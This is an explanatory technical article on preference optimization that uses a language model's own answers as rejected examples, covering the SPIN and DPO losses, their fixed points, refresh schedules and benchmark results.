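# Self-generated responses as rejected examples in preference optimization

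## What it means to reject a model's own answers

Preference optimization methods train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, pushing it towards one answer and away from the other. Developers usually apply them once a model can already follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe. In the classic version, people read two answers and pick the better one, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper version uses an answer from an existing dataset, written by a person or a stronger model, as the good one and the model's own answer as the bad one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN).

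A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers who view it this way call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The notation π_θ(y|x) means the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, assigns to answer y given prompt x. Sampling from the policy means generating an answer at random according to these probabilities, so two samples for the same prompt usually differ.

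Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains only on good answers. For a prompt x with a good answer y, the loss is −log π_θ(y|x), which falls as the model gives y more probability. In theory, the loss reaches its minimum when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the training answers, but Chen and colleagues found that the model's answers remained worse even after SFT. Preference pairs add a term for these worse answers, which the SFT loss lacks.

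In an example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The target answer, from the training dataset, opens with a disclaimer about having no current data, then says that buses have historically been the most popular choice and that the city also has trains and taxis. The model's own answer is that 55% travel by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model made these figures up. They use the target as the chosen answer and the model's as the rejected one. After a round of training, the model answers the same question with a disclaimer and no percentages. The two original answers also disagree about whether buses or cars are more popular, but no step of the method checks which answer is more accurate.

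### The loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turns such pairs into a training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big]$$

where, for either answer y,

$$h(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer (w for winner) and y_l is the rejected answer (l for loser). 𝒟 is the set of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model produced by SFT. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03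 to 0.1 as a common range for β.

The implicit reward of an answer, h(y), is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between the implicit rewards grows to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

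Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with the same weight on both. That weight is largest when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's reward exceeds the rejected answer's by a wider margin. The chosen answer can still become less probable, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards and can fall as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls by more. A higher implicit reward also doesn't guarantee a higher probability. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed that over rounds of SPIN, the target answers had higher implicit rewards than the model's own answers but lower log-probabilities.

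Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss above from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize a reward r(x, y) minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference model. The best policy under that aim is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then adopt the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in the difference, which gives the loss. The derivation therefore assumes that someone compares the two answers. Chen and colleagues derive nearly the same formula for SPIN from a game between two versions of the model, and write λ for β.

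### Three ways to build a pair

The formula doesn't specify where the two answers come from, so developers can take both from other models. For example, the chat model Zephyr-7B-beta was trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored other models' answers to prompts. Such data is off-policy, which means the model in training may never have been likely to write either answer.

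Researchers can also fix a good answer in advance and use the policy's own answer as the rejected one. SPIN does this without a judge, which is the plain method. Papers often loosely call the fixed answers human. Chen and colleagues do so in the SPIN paper, but their answers came from UltraChat200k, whose dialogues were selected from about 1.4 million generated with OpenAI's Turbo models. A stronger model therefore wrote the chosen answers in the best-known experiment of this kind, so the policy was partly learning to copy that model.

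Models' own responses are still used as rejected answers for narrower purposes, such as safety training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small language model to prefer human-written refusals over its own responses to unsafe requests. The refusals were improbable under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too much and lose other abilities. These side effects went away when the developers used a system prompt to help the model write its own refusals and made those the chosen answers. The problem in this case therefore came from the chosen answers, not the rejected ones.

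Finally, developers can draw both answers from the policy and have a judge rank them. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a model that scores answers) or a program that checks a result. In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling two answers from the reference model and asking people to label them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored the policy's answers to open-ended requests with a reward model and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped any problem where the policy's answers were all correct or all incorrect.

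The preference pairs discussed here use a fixed good answer from outside the policy as the chosen response and the policy's own answer as the rejected one. Pairs that a judge picks from the policy's own answers serve as a comparison, since their rejected answer is also self-generated but so is their chosen one.

### How fresh the rejected answers are

An answer is on-policy if the current version of the model wrote it. Every training step changes the model, so a rejected answer starts to become outdated as soon as training begins. *BPO* (2024) distinguishes online from on-policy training, two terms that are often confused. Training is online if the data include samples from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy only if the samples consistently come from the model being trained. Training on a dataset that is collected once and never updated is offline.

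Lanchantin and colleagues varied s, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. At s = 1, every step uses new answers, while at s = ∞ (offline training), the starting model writes all the answers before training begins. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and open-ended requests, they measured length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, a win rate against a fixed model's answers, judged by a model and corrected for answer length. Offline training gave 53.2%, a refresh every ten updates 81.6%, and a refresh at every update 83.1%. On Math500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 53.7% offline and 58.9% with a refresh every hundred updates, and fully online training did no better than that. Occasional refreshes thus gave nearly all the benefit. But the policy wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, so each refresh renewed both, and the gain can't be credited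 to fresh rejected answers alone.

SPIN refreshes its rejected answers once per iteration. The current model writes one answer to each prompt, training makes two passes over the resulting pairs, and the trained model then becomes both the new reference model and the writer of the next batch. After the first iteration, Chen and colleagues also keep the previous batch. The set grows from 50,000 answers to 100,000, and half of the rejected answers then come from a model one version older than the latest checkpoint. Their formal statement of the algorithm uses only the latest checkpoint. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) points out this difference between the algorithm and its official code, and concludes from trials on the smaller Gemma-2B that SPIN needs the mixture of two checkpoints. If this holds more widely, rejecting only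 the latest model's answers works less well than also rejecting some from the model before it.

### When the rejected answer is the better one

The basic method treats the policy's answer as worse than the target answer because the policy wrote it, without anyone comparing the two. This eliminates the cost of labelling preferences. The assumption is probably right most of the time when the model is weak and the target answers are good, but it can also be plainly false.

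Machine translation gives a measure of how often a model's rejected answer is better than the human reference. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared professional-grade human reference translations with those of ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model, on 2,009 sentences in each direction for five language pairs. Two automatic scoring models, neither of which used the references as a standard, rated the model's version above the human one in 73% and 60% of cases for translation into English, and in 42% and 35% for translation out of English. These aren't human judgments, and automatic scores may favor a machine's style, but even the lowest figure would mean a wrong label on about a third of the pairs.

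General chat has the same problem. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), a study of iterative training with GPT-4 as the teacher, re-implemented SPIN and found that the automatic labelling did harm. The researchers presumed that some of the student's answers had deserved to win, which is a plausible guess. A later study of the same approach, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), reports that when a judge assigned the labels, the teacher's answer was chosen in only about 30–38% of the selected pairs. This figure covers only pairs that passed a filter on the difference in ratings, so it isn't a head-to-head win rate, but it shows how far judged labels can depart from a rule that the teacher always wins.

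The DPO loss has no way to give a mislabelled pair less weight, so it pushes the policy away from a good rejected answer as strongly as from a bad one with the same probabilities. When the policy's answer is identical to the target, the two terms cancel and the pair contributes no gradient. Wang and colleagues attribute unstable training in SPIN's later iterations to this limiting case.

### Names, and two questions

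The names of these methods don't reliably indicate what goes into the pairs. In the *Recipe* for "SPIN" from verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, the current model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a rule-based ranking picks both the chosen and the rejected one. The documentation notes the departure from SPIN's fixed target answers, but results reported "with SPIN" from verl still come from a different method. The toolkit in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) implements SPIN with the dataset's answer as chosen and the generated answer as rejected. "Online DPO" is also ambiguous. Pan and colleagues use it for pairing fixed chosen answers with rejected answers from the current policy, while Lanchantin and colleagues use it for pairs in which both answers come from the policy.

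The source and quality of a rejected answer may both affect how much the policy learns from it. The policy might learn less from another model's answer than from an equally good one of its own. With the same chosen answer, it might also learn more, or less, from a near miss than from an obvious failure. Experiments can easily mix these two effects. Replacing the policy's answers with a weaker model's changes both source and quality, and even when the source stays the same, the policy's answers should improve from one iteration to the next if training works.

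Pan and colleagues argue that DPO with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers from the current policy comes close to ordinary SFT on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. On this view, the rejected answers contribute little to the gains, and SPIN's self-play is mostly an indirect way of imitating the chosen answers. Their argument depends heavily on an approximation for small β.

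## What the mathematics says a self-generated negative does

Pan and colleagues claim that the rejected answers contribute little to the direction of each training step, while Chen and colleagues' argument for SPIN is about where training ends up. But most of the apparent conflict between the two comes from their different assumptions about how often the model writes new rejected answers.

### The game behind SPIN

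In the game that Chen and colleagues set up, the opponent is p_t, the model at the start of an iteration, which writes an answer y′ to each prompt x. The main player is a function f(x, y) that is meant to score target answers, drawn from p_data, higher than the opponent's.

Chen and colleagues train the main player by passing the difference f(x, y) − f(x, y′) through the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which flattens out as the difference grows. Maximizing the average difference directly would be the simplest goal, but nothing limits that average, so the scores of the opponent's answers could fall forever.

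The next move turns the scorer into a language model. The new opponent should write answers that f scores highly, without moving too far from p_t. DPO starts from the same aim, with f here as the reward and p_t as the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p_t, which is the average log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's over the new model's answers. The solution therefore has the same form:

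$$p(y|x) \propto p_t(y|x)\,\exp\big(f(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A language model might not be able to represent this distribution. Chen and colleagues get around the problem by allowing only scorers of the form f = β log(p_θ/p_t), where p_θ is itself a language model. The best next opponent is then p_θ, so training the scorer also trains the next model. Putting this form into the logistic loss gives SPIN's objective:

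$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

Since ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), this is the DPO loss with the target as the chosen answer, p_t's answer as the rejected one, and p_t as the reference model. Chen and colleagues also allow other decreasing, convex losses, such as the hinge loss, but only the logistic loss gives the DPO form.

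In this derivation, the logistic function comes from a classifier that predicts which answer came from the dataset, whereas in DPO it models the probability that a person prefers one answer. No step assesses which answer is better, and any difference between the dataset's answers and the model's own helps the classifier, including length, formatting or opening disclaimers. The loss therefore pushes the model towards the style of the dataset's answers as readily as towards their accuracy.

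### What Chen and colleagues prove

Their Theorem 5.2 assumes a convex, decreasing loss with a negative slope at zero, and a model that can reproduce p_data exactly. If p_t already equals p_data, then p_t is a global minimum of the loss for any β, so further training can't lower the loss. The proof uses the fact that when both answers come from the same distribution, every pair is equally likely in either order. The average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) is never below ℓ(0), the loss of an unchanged model.

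The theorem also states that if p_t differs from p_data, there is some β for which p_t isn't the minimum. The proof shows that p_data has a lower loss than p_t if β is small enough.

So the theorem identifies a resting point, but it doesn't show that training reaches it. Chen and colleagues go further in their remarks and write that the process naturally converges to p_data. Their own Theorem 5.4 gives a reason for doubt. It assumes the logistic loss, training that reaches the global minimum, and a model that can represent the result. Under those assumptions, the next model is

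$$p_{t+1}(y|x) \propto p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To see why, take two answers, A and B. Among the pairs that contain both, A is the target with frequency proportional to p_data(A)·p_t(B), and B with frequency proportional to p_data(B)·p_t(A). The logistic loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the log of the ratio of these frequencies. The best score is therefore log(p_data/p_t), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The score also has to equal β log(p_{t+1}/p_t), so each log-probability moves by 1/β times the amount that would match the data, before rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1.

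With β = 1, one exact iteration lands on p_data. With a smaller β, the minimum lies beyond it.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The dataset contains A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model writes each answer half the time. Half of the training pairs then contain the same answer twice and have no effect. In 30% of all pairs, A is chosen and B rejected, and in 20% it's the other way round. The best gap between the scores is log(0.3/0.2), about 0.405.

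The model's log-odds of A, the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's, start at zero. In the data they are 0.405. Each exact iteration moves the model's log-odds toward the data's by 1/β times the remaining distance, which multiplies the error by (1 − 1/β). The same rule holds for any two answers when there are many.

| β | Error multiplied by | Probability of A after one exact iteration | After two |
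|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | −9 | 98.3% | almost 0% |

The error shrinks only if β is greater than 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, the model overshoots the data in alternating directions, by less each time. At 1/2, it alternates between the same two points, and below 1/2, the overshoot grows with each iteration. With β = 0.1, the second iteration would reduce the probability of A from 98% to less than one in a hundred trillion.

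This can't be seen in the loss, which falls from 0.693 to 0.683 in the first iteration in all four rows, the lowest value possible for these pairs. The scorer is equally good in each case, and β only determines how far the model has to move to produce the same scores.

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 until the last iteration, when they raised it to 5. They give a similar reason, that a larger value makes training more stable as the model approaches the data. But the formula implies that exact training at 0.1 would have failed long before then.

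### Why short training helps

SPIN's training stops well short of the minimum. Chen and colleagues make two passes per iteration at a peak learning rate of only 5 × 10⁻⁷, which they lower to 10⁻⁷ for the last two iterations. In the example with β = 0.1, a model that moves only a tenth of the way to its minimum, measured in log-odds, ends up exactly at 60/40. Moving less than a fifth of the way still reduces the error. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore partly control how far the model moves, a role the theorem assigns to β.

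This is a simplification, because stopping early in a real network doesn't scale every answer's movement by the same fraction. Chen and colleagues did find that most of the first iteration's gains came in the first two passes, and further passes added little and did no harm. Continued movement towards an extreme distribution would probably have lowered scores at some point. Benchmark scores are a crude measure of a distribution, though, and could miss much of it.

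The theorem also treats p_data as a known distribution over answers to each prompt, while the dataset holds only one target answer per prompt. For a single pair of different answers, the logistic loss has no minimum, since widening the gap between them always lowers it. The model doesn't widen the gap forever because training is short and the same parameters have to serve 50,000 prompts. The formula is best read as describing the direction in which training moves the model, and what happens if training continues for too long.

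### Any chosen and rejected answers

Pan and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 4.3. Let the chosen answers come from any distribution π_w and the rejected ones from any distribution π_l, independently of each other for a given prompt. The exact minimizer of the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

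This doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption about how a judge compares answers. SPIN's formula is the special case in which the rejected answers and the reference model are both p_t. Pan and colleagues also show that the same distribution minimizes

$$\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_w) - \text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_l) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term pulls the policy towards the chosen answers, the second pushes it away from the rejected ones, and the third holds it near the reference model. In SPIN, the last two terms both measure distance from the old model, p_t, and combine into −(1 − β) KL(π‖p_t). If β is below 1, the push away from the old model is stronger than the pull towards it, so the exact solution overshoots the data distribution.

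The general formula also covers SPIN's official code, in which half of the rejected answers after the first iteration come from an older checkpoint. In the worked example with β = 0.1, the model writes A 98% of the time after one exact iteration, but A makes up only 74% of the rejected answers because half come from the model's 50/50 predecessor. The second iteration then reduces the probability of A to about 8%. That is still a bad result, but using only the latest model's answers would reduce it to nearly zero. This may explain why Alami and colleagues found that SPIN needs the mixture, although their models also stopped short of the exact minimum.

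When the rejected answers come from both the latest model and its predecessor, and only the latest model matches the data, the loss still pushes that model away from the data. Alami and colleagues call this standard setup inconsistent, because the rejected answers come from two checkpoints while the reference model is only the latest one. Their variant uses a reference model that blends the latest checkpoint with the original base model. This limits drift, but even a model that matched the data perfectly would move part of the way back towards the base model in the next iteration.

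### When the quality of rejected answers matters

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the chosen answers limit how well the model can perform, while the quality of the rejected answers may matter much less. They argue that two distributions of rejected answers can differ a lot and still give similar ratios π_w/π_l, as long as they differ only where the chosen answers are rare.

An example with three kinds of answer shows when this works. Suppose the reference model's answers are 30% good, 60% near misses and 10% nonsense, while the chosen answers are 70% good, 29% near misses and 1% nonsense. To keep the arithmetic simple, let β be 1.

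- If the reference model also writes the rejected answers, the exact solution matches the chosen answers, at 70%, 29% and 1%.
- If a weaker model writes them, with shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, the solution is about 71%, 29% and almost no nonsense. The rejected answers are much worse, but the result hardly changes.
- If another source writes 5% good answers, 85% near misses and 10% nonsense, the solution is about 95%, 5% and close to zero. This source produces no more nonsense than the reference model does, but the result is very different.

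How far training shifts the balance between two answers depends on how often each appears among the rejected answers. Extra nonsense does not affect the balance between good answers and near misses, since the weaker model still writes one good answer for every two near misses. Changing that ratio has a large effect, even when the average quality of the rejected answers is similar.

The formula describes the end of training on unlimited data, so it also doesn't show that bad rejected answers increase the amount of data needed. In the second case, only 30% of the rejected answers are good ones or near misses, compared with 90% when the reference model writes them. The other pairs mostly teach the policy to avoid nonsense it seldom wrote anyway. Learning to tell a good answer from a near miss would therefore take roughly three times as many pairs.

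Pan and colleagues' argument also fails for answers that are rare among the chosen ones but even rarer among the rejected ones. If an answer appears once in a thousand chosen answers and once in ten thousand rejected ones, the ratio is 10. At β = 0.1, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, which multiplies the answer's weight by ten billion. Using the policy's own answers as the rejected ones reduces this risk somewhat, because an answer the policy is likely to give will also appear among them. If the rejected answers come from a different model, that answer may never appear among them, and then nothing in the rejected data limits its weight.

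### Fresh rejected answers cancel out

The results so far concern the end of training on a fixed batch of pairs. Pan and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 concerns single steps, in a setting where the current policy writes new rejected answers for every step and the chosen answers stay fixed. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big], \quad w = \sigma\big(h(y_l) - h(y_w)\big)$$

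where h is the implicit reward. The theorem depends on a short identity. If y comes from the policy itself, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Lowering the probability of a policy's own answers, with equal weight on each, changes nothing on average. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so lowering some raises others. If a policy writes A and B equally often and training lowers the probability of whichever one it wrote, the effects cancel out.

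The weights w aren't quite equal, but when the implicit rewards are small, w is close to 1/2 + (h(y_l) − h(y_w))/4. The constant 1/2 leaves an SFT gradient on the chosen answers, and the rejected answers drop out by the identity. They have an effect only through the smaller term, which pushes an answer down harder if training has already made it more probable. Averaged over the policy's answers, this is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. Pan and colleagues arrive at

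$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

With β = 0.1, the KL term has a weight of 0.05, so the pull towards the reference model is weak. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that this kind of training and continued SFT produce nearly identical scores.

The approximation can fail even when β is small, because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio that covers the whole answer. If β is 0.1 and the log-ratios of the two answers differ by 10, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximation gives 0.25. If they differ by 40, the true weight is 0.02 and the approximation gives −0.5, which would train the model in the wrong direction. In an answer of 400 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), an average shift of 0.1 per token is enough to produce a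 difference of 40.

Pan and colleagues also leave out a correction to the weight on the chosen answers, which they describe as of order β. Once multiplied by the β in front, the correction is as large as the KL term they keep. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, the policy settles at 59.5% for A under their approximation. The exact value is 59.1%, so the correction accounts for about half of the shift away from 60%. Both values are close to what SFT would give, and the main conclusion still holds.

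The exact resting point follows from Theorem 4.3, by letting the policy itself be the source of the rejected answers:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_w(y|x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

This is a blend of the chosen answers and the reference model, and it never overshoots. With the same data, loss and β, the result is 98/2 when the rejected answers come from a frozen model and 59/41 when they are updated as the policy changes.

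The cancellation requires that training use the policy's answers without selecting among them. If a program checks the answers and rejects only wrong ones, the average of ∇ log π_θ over the rejected answers is the gradient of the log of the total probability of a wrong answer. Training against the rejected answers then makes mistakes less likely, so these answers provide information of their own. Theorem 4.5 therefore doesn't cover methods in which a judge or a checker selects what to reject.

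### SPIN's first step and its later ones

SPIN lies between the two extremes because it regenerates the rejected answers once per iteration. At the first step, the rejected answers come from the current policy, and every implicit reward is zero, which makes every weight exactly 1/2. The identity therefore holds exactly, and the expected gradient is β/2 times the SFT gradient. The constant factor makes little difference with RMSProp, the optimizer Chen and colleagues used, because RMSProp divides each gradient by its recent typical size.

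In any single batch, the rejected answers still push the parameters somewhere. But for a given prompt, this push has no average direction and is unrelated to the push from the target answer. At the first step, a self-generated negative only adds noise to an SFT update. (In later iterations of the official code, the half of the rejected answers that come from an older checkpoint don't cancel, and push the policy away from that checkpoint from the start.)

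After the first step, the policy changes but the rejected answers still come from p_t, so pushing them down moves the policy away from p_t. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, SFT's push towards A falls to zero when the policy produces A 60% of the time. SPIN's push is then still at 90% of its initial strength, because the rejected answers are still half A and half B. If they were newly sampled from the current policy, 60% would be A, and only a slight pull back to the reference model would remain.

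On average, a self-generated negative adds to SFT because it is slightly out of date. Refreshing the negatives at every step would remove most of the effect, and training to the minimum on a single batch would exaggerate it. This dependence on the refresh schedule also limits what Theorem 4.5 implies about SPIN, because Pan and colleagues assume a schedule that SPIN doesn't follow.

The idea is older than language-model alignment. In noise-contrastive estimation, a model learns a distribution by telling real data apart from samples of a fixed noise source. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, proved that if a copy of the model replaces the noise source after every step, the expected gradient is half that of maximum likelihood, the objective SFT uses. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks, which train a generator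 against a separate classifier, presents all three methods as strategies in a single game.

Goodfellow also pointed out that the objectives differ even though the gradients match. Each new copy of the model creates a new objective, but its value is always the same because the classifier can't tell the model from its copy. SPIN would behave the same way if it replaced both the rejected answers and the reference model at every step. Its loss would start each step at 0.693 however good the model had become, so the loss curve couldn't show progress.

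Even with SPIN's normal schedule, the training signal fades as the model approaches the data. T-SPIN, a variant Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, adds what they call "historical advantages" to guide training when this happens.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Another derivation leads to the same contrast without a game. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of good behavior and looks for a reward that would explain them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply it to language models as a problem with two levels. The lower level finds the policy that maximizes a given reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The upper level adjusts the reward so that this policy gives the target answers the highest possible probability. They prove that the gradient of the upper level is

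$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \nabla \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y}|x)}\right]$$

where y is a target answer and ỹ is one that the current policy wrote. The policy's own answer appears because only differences in reward matter. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward would leave the best policy unchanged, so the gradient compares the reward of the target with the reward that the policy already earns.

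Li and colleagues believe that this contrast is the main reason their methods can distinguish preferred answers from others. But the identity from the previous derivation applies here too. The reference model doesn't depend on θ, and ỹ comes from the current policy, so the second term averages to zero and leaves the SFT gradient. This is expected because the upper level maximizes the log-probability of the target answers, exactly as SFT does. Any difference from SFT must come from something else, such as a restricted reward, outdated samples or the logistic function that Li and colleagues apply to the difference in practice.

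In their own illustration, a reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the dataset contains only the third. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, the inverse method gives it a probability of e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is about 58% when R and β both equal 1. The other two answers keep some probability because the reward is limited, and SPIN's loss has no such limit.

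Li and colleagues describe SPIN as the case of their algorithm with a single round of sampling. They prove that, over T rounds of K updates each, the expected squared size of the gradient at the best point along the way is at most of order 1/√(TK) + 1/T. This bound shrinks to zero only if the number of rounds grows, so it doesn't show that the gradient vanishes in one long round. Even with many rounds, it shows only that the gradient approaches zero at some point during training, and Li and colleagues say it isn't clear what the policy converges to.

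Their experiments vary the number of sampling rounds, which bears on the prediction that more frequent refreshes bring training closer to SFT. The starting model, the same 7-billion-parameter one that Chen and colleagues used, averaged 59.48 on six benchmarks. After about two passes over the data in total, the average was 60.32 with one round, 60.71 with five and 59.85 with eight. After about four passes, it was 61.02 with two rounds, 61.03 with ten and 60.25 with sixteen. The most frequent refreshes gave the smallest gains at both lengths, as the derivation would suggest. But the differences are around one point or less, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model showed no such pattern, with every average within half a point of its starting score.

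Li and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit a pure SFT account. They trained on only the preferred answers from a public preference dataset, then compared the probabilities of preferred and non-preferred answers to held-out prompts. The model trained with SFT gave the non-preferred answers higher probability, while both versions of the inverse method favored the preferred ones, though none of the methods had trained on non-preferred answers. The expected gradient can't explain this if the samples are fresh and the weights are equal. For the version that trains the policy directly, the most likely explanation is the outdated samples and the logistic weighting. The other version trains a separate reward model.

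## Benchmark trials of self-play fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, a chat model that Hugging Face built by running SFT on the 2023 model Mistral-7B with the UltraChat200k dataset. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and kept only the first question and answer of each conversation. SPIN used these answers, which OpenAI models had written, as the chosen responses, so the model had already trained on them.

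The main measure in the self-play fine-tuning trials was the average score on six benchmarks from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. These cover science questions (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), academic subjects (MMLU), questions that test for popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

| Training | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
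| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more pass of SFT on UltraChat200k | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |
| SPIN, first iteration | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, second iteration | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, third iteration | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| SPIN, fourth iteration | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| SPIN, fourth iteration, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 |

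The average benchmark score rose by 5 points over four iterations, with each iteration adding less than the one before. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for 78% of the total gain, while MMLU and Winogrande ended slightly below where they started. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 in three iterations.

Part of the gain looks like recovery from the earlier SFT. Before any chat training, Mistral-7B scored 37.7% on GSM8K in *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and 37.5% in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024). SFT lowered the score to about 27%, and four iterations of SPIN raised it to 39%. Yin and colleagues also report an average of 60.84 for the original Mistral-7B on the same six benchmarks, almost exactly what the chat model scored after one iteration of SPIN. Scores from different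 papers aren't strictly comparable, but the GSM8K gap is too large for differences in evaluation to explain.

Sample answers from Chen and colleagues show that the model improved unevenly. One prompt asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with nearby towns. The target answer says that the writer has no current data and suggests checking official statistics. After three iterations, the model has learned to open with a similar disclaimer, but it then cites a 2019 PwC report with growth forecasts of 2.3% for Horsham and 2.8% for the region, figures it may have made up. In another example, the starting model wrongly says that two addresses in Bonn are the same place. The first iteration repeats the mistake and adds an invented history of the building, and the second answers correctly.

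### What the comparisons leave open

Chen and colleagues saw GSM8K scores fall slightly after SFT, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks. In their work on T-SPIN, Wang and colleagues ran SFT from the same starting model on the same UltraChat200k data, and the score rose from 25.9% to 42.3%. SPIN stayed below 42.3% in both trials. Differences in learning rate or prompt format could explain the discrepancy, but the starting model could clearly still improve with SFT on these answers.

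Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on equal amounts of data, using the average score across ten tasks. The starting model scored 38.56. Two passes of SFT over 50,000 target answers raised this to 40.65. SPIN, with the same number of targets, scored 39.84 after two iterations, peaked at 41.14 after the third and ended at 40.62 after the fifth. SFT matched SPIN's final score without any rejected answers and with much less computation.

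In the original trial, SPIN had a higher average score than a DPO model, but the DPO model was trained on different prompts, and other models wrote both its chosen and its rejected answers. Any of these differences could explain SPIN's higher score. Chen and colleagues report no run that kept SPIN's target answers but took the rejected answers from another model. Such a run would have directly tested whether it matters that the policy wrote the rejected answers.

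Chen and colleagues compared fresh rejected answers with old ones by continuing to train on the first batch instead of starting a second iteration. Extra passes over that batch never raised scores to the level of the second iteration, so they concluded that repeated iterations are necessary. But the second iteration also had a new reference model and twice as many pairs, half of them with rejected answers from the first batch.

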